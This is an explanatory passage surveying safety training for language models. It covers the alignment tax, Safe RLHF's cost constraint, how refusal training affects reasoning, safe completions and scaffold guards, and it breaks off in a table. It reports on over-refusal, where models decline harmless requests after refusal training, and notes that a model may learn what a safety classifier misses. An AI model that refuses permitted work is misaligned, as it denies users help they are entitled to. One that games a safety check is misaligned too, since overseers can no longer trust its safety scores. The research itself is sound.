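At an earlier stage of the project, many of the language models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. When Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness and helpfulness scores separately, they found that harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

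They blamed the way they had collected the data. Workers in the harm task picked the worse answer, so the data showed the model what to avoid but contained few good responses to a dangerous request. The model could easily learn to say "I can't answer that", and it was hard to find a response that scored higher. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it.

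Their partial remedy was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This made the assistant more useful by reducing the share of its training that concerned safety, without a better safety rule. However, models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both helpfulness and safety.

### The tax in newer models

The finding that large models escape the alignment tax doesn't always hold. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The model's agreement with people's choices rose from 61.6% to 65.4%, while its average score on general tests fell from 76.9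 to 71.5.

The difference probably comes partly from the starting point. Bai and colleagues began with models that had never learned to answer questions well and so had a lot to gain. The Llama model had already been through post-training, and training it on four-year-old comparisons of weaker models' answers could easily make it worse. As with InstructGPT, the loss came from training for helpfulness, without any safety labels.

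Kim and colleagues also found that how much general ability the model loses depends on which comparisons it is trained on. They sorted the comparisons by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the answers. Training on those where it had almost no preference lowered general ability by 0.08 points and improved agreement by 3.33 points. Training on another group, where its preference was stronger, improved agreement by the same amount but lowered general ability by 0.84 points. When the model already agrees with the label, the update changes its weights but teaches it little, and when it strongly disagrees, reversing its preference takes a large change.

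Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also did more damage. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so when one answer is 300 tokens longer than the other, the update largely reflects length. A developer could therefore cut the alignment tax substantially by choosing better pairs, without asking people to change what they value.

Unlike RLHF, the method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds data intended to improve a model's alignment while the model is still learning from general text. Average test scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though factual recall and instruction following were largely unchanged. The paper suggests that some of the drop may come from diluting a data mix that its makers had tuned for those tests. Part of a measured alignment tax can therefore be a side effect of changing the data mix, whatever the new data contains.

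### Keeping the two jobs apart

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

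The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, *R*. The harm rankings and safety marks train a cost model, *C*, which should give unsafe answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below it. Ideally, the language model would maximise *R* while keeping *C* at or below zero for every answer it might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average:

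maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0.

The margin *d* makes the limit stricter. With *d* = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a penalty whose weight can change:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0 of { −E[*R*] + λ(E[*C*] + *d*) }.

In effect, each answer earns *R* − λ*C*. The multiplier does the same job as the drone's α, but it rises while the model is over the limit and falls while the model is under it. In the second of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues started λ at 0.5, with *d* = 3 and the update rule

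ln λ_new = ln λ_old + 0.04 × λ_old × (E[*C*] + *d*).

Suppose the model can answer every prompt in one of two ways. A full answer is useful but harmful, with *R* = 4 and *C* = 1. A cautious answer has *R* = 1 and *C* = −4. The model always gives whichever answer scores higher, and the drift penalty has no effect.

| | Average cost before update | λ after update | Full answer earns | Cautious answer earns |
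|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 3.46 | 3.17 |
| Update 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 3.41 | 3.36 |
| Update 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 3.35 | 3.60 |
| Update 4 | −4 | 0.63 | 3.37 | 3.53 |

At first the full answer scores higher, so the model gives it. The average cost is then 1, which is 4 above the limit, so λ rises. After the third update the cautious answer scores higher, and the model switches to it. This brings the average cost below the limit, so λ starts to fall.

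The two answers score the same at λ = 0.6. A real model changes gradually, and it could settle there on a mixture of 80% cautious answers and 20% harmful ones, which exactly meets the limit because 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3. A limit on average cost can therefore allow one harmful answer in five, because very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Raising *d* to 4 would rule out the harmful answers here, but the formula doesn't give the right margin when costs vary from prompt to prompt.

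### How well the separation worked

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, human judges found harm in 2.45% of its answers. People also rated the answers 364 points higher for helpfulness on the Elo scale used for chess players. On the usual version of that scale, the final model's answer would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with the original's. Its harmlessness rating rose by 238 points, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

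The more informative test compares this method with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues trained seven models on *R* − ν*C*, with ν between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but in GPT-4's evaluations those models still improved less than the one trained with the moving multiplier.

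They also repeated the first round with ordinary labels, asking workers for one overall preference. That model became notably more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. The workers found this task harder, agreeing with each other on 61.65% of overall judgements, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the apparent noise in overall labels probably comes from people weighing the two aims differently.

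This is good evidence that separate labels help, at least for a weak 7-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show that safety training made the model more capable, because the helpfulness scores measure which answers people liked, and training for helpfulness was half of the method.

The protection is in the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a guard that somebody could switch off. Dai and colleagues still recommend extra checks before and after the model runs. One reason to agree is that their cost model's accuracy in classifying answers fell from 95.6% on the first round's test data to about 85% in the next two rounds, after the researchers had begun adding prompts designed to break the model.

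### Knowledge, access and obedience

RLHF clearly makes language models more useful. Whether that counts as added capability depends on whether it gives the model new knowledge, improves the model's use of existing knowledge, or only makes the model more likely to follow instructions.

The comparisons can hold little new knowledge. Even if InstructGPT's labellers had ranked nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts, the rankings would have contained less than 100 kilobytes of information. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, and notes that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

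*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a more recent attempt to measure this, supports the same conclusion. It measures how long a program has to be to get strong performance out of a given model. Before post-training, the program often needed megabytes or gigabytes. Afterwards, less than a kilobyte was enough for mathematics, translation and following instructions. This is strong evidence that post-training makes abilities much easier to reach, but weaker evidence that the model already had them all, since a program of several gigabytes could itself supply a good deal of ability.

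Bai and colleagues' work on code is a clearer case of RLHF improving access to existing skills. They applied RLHF to models that had already learned Python, using conversations that contained almost no code. The large models became better at programming, but the versions without RLHF did slightly better when their prompts included a couple of good examples, so the skill was already present. They also found that for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as it would if RLHF were making small adjustments to existing behaviour. They offered this relationship only as a possible way to tell new skills from old ones.

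Safety and access to knowledge can overlap. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time and InstructGPT 69% of the time. The user gets a better assistant and is less likely to be misled.

Another large part of the improvement came from following instructions better. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, though the smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge. It scored 55% on HellaSwag without worked examples, compared with 78% for the larger one.

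That also makes it better at causing harm when asked. Ouyang and colleagues had both 175-billion-parameter models continue passages of text and rated the results for toxicity with an automatic tool.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, RLHF made almost no difference. RLHF made the model more responsive to whoever gave the instructions, which improves safety only if that person means well. OpenAI acknowledged that such models may be easier to misuse and said that solving this would require the models to refuse some requests.

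Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the idea that post-training only brings out what is already in the model. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers updated little besides the post-training. But he expects the theory to hold only for light post-training, and not when a large share of a model's computing power goes to reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

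Researchers still disagree about whether the newer kind of training, which rewards correct answers, expands a model's abilities. According to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), some studies look at which problems a model can solve given many attempts, while others check the individual steps of its reasoning and report that its abilities have expanded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this source of reward with RLHF. Even if the second group of studies is right, gains from practising mathematics should not be attributed to safety feedback just because both happen during the same post-training.

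RLHF is safety work and, in a fairly narrow sense, capability work. The early experiments provide much stronger evidence that it improves instruction-following and access to a model's existing abilities than that it adds knowledge. Both improvements can matter a great deal in practice, because people have little use for an ability they can't access, whether their purpose is legitimate or criminal.

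### What one score can hide

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 prompts, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 are dangerous. The score rises by one point on each ordinary prompt and falls by five on each dangerous one. The average rises by 0.4 points, so the developer sees progress. If the developer scored the two groups separately, the decline in safety would be obvious.

A developer can give safety less weight in training without deciding to care less about it. Adding more coding questions reduces the share of dangerous prompts, and asking labellers to reward thorough answers makes refusals look worse. Either change could be sensible by itself. Bai and colleagues could tell that their early assistants had learned too much caution and too little helpfulness only because they plotted the scores for each separately.

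An average score also lets many small improvements offset one disaster. Bai and colleagues see no good reason to use the preference score directly as the reward, and say that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst answers. The separate cost model in later work makes this easier, though a limit on average cost has the same weakness as an average score.

Safety training and skill training can't be separated completely. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine is both unhelpful and harmful. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes a single phase of preference tuning meant to prevent hate speech, reduce made-up facts and improve instruction following. Separate labels also cost more. Once the cost score is part of training, a low score is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have learned what the cost model misses. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45%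 is more convincing because it comes from people judging the answers, not from the score that training had pushed down.

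## Refusal training and its effect on reasoning

Comparing whole answers teaches a model to refuse only indirectly. Developers can teach it directly by collecting harmful requests, pairing each with a refusal and training the model to reproduce the refusals. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the loss for each example is

loss = −log π(refusal | request).

For a reasoning model, each example also contains a passage of reasoning to reproduce.

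Reinforcement learning can teach the same behaviour with a reward. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had another language model grade each response from 1 to 5. For a harmless request, the grade *h* measures helpfulness and the reward is (*h* − 1)/4. For a harmful request, the grader rates the harm in the answer, *a*, and in the reasoning, *t*, and the reward is

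0.75 × (5 − *a*)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − *t*)/4.

A model that refuses after working out all the harmful details in its reasoning has *a* = 1 and *t* = 5, and scores 0.75. Without the harmless requests, the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Latif and colleagues also tracked the open OLMo 3 models through post-training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in one test. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% in the ordinary version and 8.9% in the reasoning version. Preference training then raised both figures, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning they were 3.9% and 7.6%. Most of the reduction in unsafe answers therefore came from supervised fine-tuning. Most of the evidence about the downsides of refusal training also comes from this kind of fine-tuning.

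### Ten minutes of refusal training

*Safety Tax* (March 2025) measured this loss of reasoning ability with a simplified version of the process companies use to build reasoning models. A developer first trains an ordinary model on worked solutions to hard problems, then trains the resulting reasoning model to refuse. The researchers downloaded three finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all derived from the same Qwen model, and did the refusal training themselves. Each run made five passes over 1,000 examples.

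The study compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning passages written by a DeepSeek model. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, one of the three models. The reasoning tests are competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

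| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs and almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen model.

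Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer. Training another of the models, LIMO, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The third model lost only 1 point on GPQA. It had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek, which was in effect the source of SafeChain's data too. *Safety Tax* suggests that data resembling a model's own output does less damage.

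The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this two-stage process. But the refusal stage contained only harmful questions, so nothing in it reinforced the model's mathematical reasoning. InstructGPT's developers had recovered most of their model's lost performance by mixing ordinary text into the training.

### Why learning to refuse disturbs mathematics

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the model gives the example's next word a low probability. The loss pushes that word's score up with a strength of one minus its probability, so the strength is 0.1 for a word at 0.9 and 0.9 for a word at 0.1. The same weights produce refusals and the working for mathematics problems, so a large push towards somebody else's style can disrupt both. DirectRefusal adds another risk, because a model trained to think briefly and stop may start doing so on problems that need long working.

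Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured how surprising several datasets were to the models that would learn from them. Qwen3-1.7B gave each token of STAR-1, a safety dataset written with the help of a larger model, an average probability of about 14%. For refusals that Qwen3-1.7B had written itself, the figure was about 65%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from perplexities of 7.35 and 1.55.)

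In a more direct test, two models of similar size wrote safety data for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on data from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.5 points after training on its own data. A mismatch in style, or something closely tied to it, can evidently do a lot of harm even when the teacher is no larger than the student.

### Rewriting the refusals

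If foreign wording causes the damage, rewording the examples should reduce it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model they were about to train to restate each passage of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, a program restored the original text. The fine-tuning itself stayed the same.

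One study tested how safety training affects reasoning in s1.1-7B, using three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests. One of these safety tests, WildJailbreak, consists of requests with deliberately misleading wording.

| Dataset | Wording | Reasoning | Safe responses, average | Safe responses, WildJailbreak |
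|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| DirectRefusal | Rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| STAR-1 | Rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| R1-ACT | Rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 30 of the 39 points lost, but rewriting STAR-1 recovered only 3 of 17, so foreign wording can't explain the whole loss. Even the best rewritten dataset left a 9-point loss.

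When the model learned from rewritten DirectRefusal data, its protection against the misleading requests fell by 7.6 points. Training s1.1-32B on rewritten data also raised its reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before safety training, but lowered its safety on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%. Some of the recovered ability therefore came with weaker protection against the requests least like the training data.

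Xie and colleagues got their best result with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting reasoning score. Training on the originally worded data with QLoRA left all three safety scores exactly unchanged, which is odd enough that the comparison is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

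### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, trains a model on its own responses, whereas rewriting still starts from another model's text. They precede each harmful request with an instruction saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. They then delete the instruction and keep the reasoning and refusal as a training example. The model answers harmless requests as usual. They discard anything that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels unsafe, and train the model on the rest.

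Their argument for this uses the KL divergence, the distance measure behind RLHF's drift penalty. Suppose the classifier accepts a share α of the model's own responses to a request. For any training target that contains only accepted responses,

KL(target ‖ model) = −log α + KL(target ‖ model's own accepted responses).

The first term applies to every safe target and is 0.22 if α is 80%. The second term is zero only if the target consists of the model's own safe responses in their original proportions. ThinkSafe meets this condition for harmless requests. For harmful ones, the added instruction changes the proportions somewhat, and Lee and colleagues derive a limit on how much. They caution that a small distance doesn't by itself guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

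| Model | Reasoning, before → after | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 → 44.0 | 52.8% → 38.0% | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 → 77.2 | 43.0% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 → 78.4 | 38.4% → 7.4% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 → 67.6 | 49.7% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 1.6% |

Two of these models improved at reasoning, but this probably has little to do with safety. On Qwen3-8B, every safety method in the comparison raised the average score, including DirectRefusal, which reached 78.0. Most of ThinkSafe's gain on that model came from GPQA, where the untrained model scored 50.7 and all six methods scored between 57.8 and 61.2. Since such different methods all produced a gain, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a change in the length or format of answers.

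The DirectRefusal result also shows how much the tax depends on how the model is trained. Training on the same kind of data lowered s1.1-32B's score by 31 points in *Safety Tax* but lowered Qwen3-4B's by only 0.2 points here. Besides using different models, the two studies trained them differently. Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added weights at a low learning rate, whereas *Safety Tax* updated the whole network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

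Refusal training examples need to include some reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from theirs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B became less safe and its reasoning score dropped to 64.1. They suspect that switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupts the model's learned behavior.

Llama Guard both selected the training data and scored the three harmfulness tests, so a model could improve its safety figures partly by learning what Llama Guard accepts. The method also assumes that the model can already recognise a harmful request, which may not be true of a model without safety training.

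### Rewards, difficulty and conflicting updates

Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning and try to prevent the tax instead of repairing it. They write the tax as

*T*_r = max(0, *J*_r(θ₀) − *J*_r(θ)),

where *J*_r is the expected score on harmless reasoning problems, and θ₀ and θ are the model's weights before and after safety training.

After a short warm-up on 100 examples, their method, SAVeR², samples several responses to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For harmful requests, the score adds up four rewards:

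- the reasoning identifies the danger
- neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content
- the answer agrees with the reasoning
- the refusal offers something useful, such as a safe alternative

GPT-4o, another language model, assigns the rewards that the researchers call verifiable, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for rewards from a simple deterministic function, such as a program that checks a sum. GPT-4o agreed with human graders 90% to 94% of the time, which is good, but a model could still learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

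If every response in a group gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group. Sun and colleagues therefore measure each request's difficulty as one minus the average reward the model earns on it. They drop the easiest tenth of requests and favour those of medium difficulty. Training on randomly chosen requests did not converge.

They also train on mathematics, coding and general problems at the same time, and compare the two updates at every step. Let *g*_s be the change in the weights that improves safety fastest and *g*_r the change that improves reasoning fastest. If the two conflict, their dot product is negative, and the method replaces *g*_s with

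*g*_s − [(*g*_s · *g*_r) / ‖*g*_r‖²] × *g*_r.

In a model with only two weights, suppose *g*_r = (1, 0) and *g*_s = (−3, 4). The −3 would undo progress on reasoning, so the formula removes it and leaves (0, 4). The safety update then does not harm reasoning if the step is very small. For real steps, Sun and colleagues prove that the tax stays within a limit that grows with the square of the step size. The protection also covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training problems.

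This training nearly eliminated the loss of capability. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. However, the 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss of 10 of the test's 166 problems. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The small gains can't be credited to safety training, because the models were practising mathematics and code throughout.

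The projection's contribution to this is less certain. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH500, and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on the coding test. Most of the difference from the *Safety Tax* results probably comes from gentler training and from including ordinary problems alongside refusals.

The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. However, its training had included misleading requests from other collections, so the test differed from the training data more in wording than in the type of request. Sun and colleagues also tested the model on a benchmark of moral choices, which is further from the training data. It scored 74.6, compared with 69.2 for the same model trained on STAR-1 instead, but judging a moral dilemma is a different task from refusing a dangerous request.

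### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training also causes over-refusal, which mathematics tests don't detect. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to training updates on one request affecting others that the network processes similarly. Toxic and merely toxic-looking requests stay similar in this way throughout training. The chance of refusing an entirely normal prompt also reaches about 10% in the early and middle phases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of surface cues, and finds that data which made models harder to misuse also tended to make them refuse more harmless requests.

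A very small dataset is enough to cause over-refusal. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten examples from STAR-1, after which it responded safely to 98.2% of harmful requests. They take this as evidence that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. But the model also answered only 30.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, down from 100% before training. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

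Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data reduces wrongful refusals. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 47.7% to 22.3%, averaged over three tests, and lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. The model had refused 4.7% before training, so much of the problem remained. Another option is to change what the refusals contain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on the reasons for refusing without any statement of refusal, and they wrongly refused fewer requests at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

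Measurements of over-refusal vary so much between laboratories that a single published figure is weak evidence about a dataset's effect. Three studies tested the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on XSTest after training on STAR-1. Lee and colleagues found that it refused 2.4% of harmless prompts, Sun and colleagues found 30%, and *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found 36.4%. Lee and colleagues' lighter training method may explain part of the gap, and the studies may also have judged refusals differently.

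Safety scores also depend on which tests are used. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 98.4% of the requests in three tests but harmful answers to 40% of those in a fourth. A developer who had run only the first three would have thought the model was safe.

Nearly all of these studies used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and fixed sets of prompts sent one at a time. They don't show how much refusal training weakens reasoning in the largest commercial models, whose developers combine safety data with far more data of other kinds. They also don't cover models that act on a user's behalf. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that a refuse-or-comply score doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within its authority.

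### From refusals to safe completions

A flat refusal is often a poor answer even when some caution is right. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that research has been moving towards explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. GPT-5's predecessor, o3, had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable. It fully answered one question about igniting fireworks and refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

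The newer method judges the output instead. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by suggesting something safer. Here are some invented scores for a question about how car thieves work:

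| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old rule, the model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. Now it must consider whether its response would make harm materially easier, so it may give a broad overview of car theft.

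Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made the model safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and more helpful on every kind of request. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. These experiments didn't test mathematics or other general reasoning, so they don't show whether safe completions harm reasoning less than refusal training does.

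On a favourable reading, refusals have become more precise. The model withholds only the dangerous part of an answer, and the human reviewers, who never saw OpenAI's policy, agreed that this was at least as safe. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

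A more sceptical reading is that helpfulness scores now partly determine where the boundary lies. In the invented table, the response that slightly breaks the policy gets the highest reward, because its extra helpfulness outweighs the safety deduction. Multiplying the two scores rules out serious violations but lets helpfulness make up for mild ones, which is looser than the paper's stated aim of strict adherence. In the matched comparison, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, which fits this concern.

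Both readings can be true. The evidence favours greater precision on ambiguous requests, where flat refusals worked worst. On clearly malicious requests, a developer could keep most of the benefit by giving no credit for helpfulness to any response that breaks the policy.

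## Constraints built into the software around an agent

Refusal training builds the safeguard into the model's weights, but a scaffold can constrain a model without changing them. A language model acts by writing text, such as a command to edit a file, which has no effect until the scaffold runs it. The scaffold can check the command first, block it and return an error message. The model can then try something else.

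*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a typical version of this loop. The guard lets a proposed tool call through, blocks it, or returns a correction, such as a note that the call lacks a required user ID. The agent may retry up to a set number of times. If the agent still fails, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

A shield in reinforcement learning often chooses the replacement for a blocked action, but a scaffold usually leaves that choice to the model. The scaffold's error message stays in the model's input, so it can affect what the model does for the rest of the task. The model's policy without the scaffold doesn't change, so both the protection and any gain in performance depend on the scaffold.

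### A rejected edit in SWE-agent

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-agent*, a scaffold for fixing bugs in real software projects, and tested it mainly with GPT-4 Turbo. The model changes code with an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file. After each edit, the scaffold runs flake8, which checks Python code for mistakes without running it. If flake8 finds a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an undefined name, the scaffold undoes the edit.

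In one example, the model was editing a function called `basic_chain` in a library for modelling solar power. Its new version left `orientation_strategy` out of the function's list of inputs. Code further down still used that name, so flake8 reported an undefined name twice. The scaffold restored the file and sent the model the two errors, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code. The model could use these to resend the edit with the missing input included.

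Yang and colleagues tried shorter error messages during development. When the message left out the type of error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the edited code, it repeated the same faulty command more often. Without the original code, it had to rely on a copy from several turns earlier and sometimes edited the wrong version.

On a set of 300 bugs, the agent fixed 18.0% with the syntax check and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine bugs that chance could plausibly produce. The check also left many mistakes unrepaired. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after the first try failed. Later models fix far more of these bugs, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

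Even a check meant only to help with the task can hinder it. If removing `orientation_strategy` had been the goal, the model would have had to delete every use of the name first, because the scaffold rejects half-finished changes. It couldn't make the whole change in one edit either, because the function was longer than the scaffold's 100-line window.

### Letting a model write the check

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model write the kind of check that Yang and colleagues wrote by hand. They started from a chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's smaller models. They removed any lists of available moves from the descriptions of 145 text-based games, then asked the same model to write code that would prevent illegal moves in those games.

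The code has two main functions. One proposes a move and the other judges whether a move is legal. The model improves them in a loop:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps in total, stopping when it makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. A critic collects up to five failures with their error messages.
3. The model rewrites the code. If the legality function accepted an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If that function had correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function needs work.
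4. The program stores each version in a tree and chooses which one to refine next.

The choice in the last step uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible success rate for each version and picks the version with the highest rate. This often picks versions with a good record, but occasionally tries one with little data. The loop stops when every move is legal or time runs out. In the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to compare players, the loop took 14.5 rounds on average, and chess took 64.

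In fresh tests, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games. Lou and colleagues then used it as a guard. Gemini-2.5-Flash proposed a move, the legality function checked it, and if the move was illegal, the scaffold prompted Flash again with a warning. With this guard, Flash won 56.3% and lost 38.2% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro across 16 two-player games. In 16 one-player games, Flash's average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

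Lou and colleagues also had the model write code that plays the whole game. To do this, they changed the search score to 0 for an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the game's reward. The resulting programs averaged 0.870 on the one-player games, slightly more than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. They needed no language model during play, because the code now chose the moves itself instead of only guarding against illegal ones.

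Without the code, Flash would presumably make illegal moves again. Lou and colleagues hope to train the scaffolds' gains back into the model so that the whole system could keep improving itself. Training would then teach the model a rule about legal moves that code had enforced at run time.

### Rules in plain language

Code enforces the checks in SWE-agent and AutoHarness. Many developers instead write plain-language rules in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, and rely on the model to follow them. For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 of these files from GitHub and tested how such rules affect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6.

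The researchers began with 500 real bug reports and ran the agent three times on each without rules. It solved 47% of them in all three runs and 27% in none. From the rest, they kept 58 tasks where rules could make a difference. They then ran the agent once on each task with each kind of rule file.

| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
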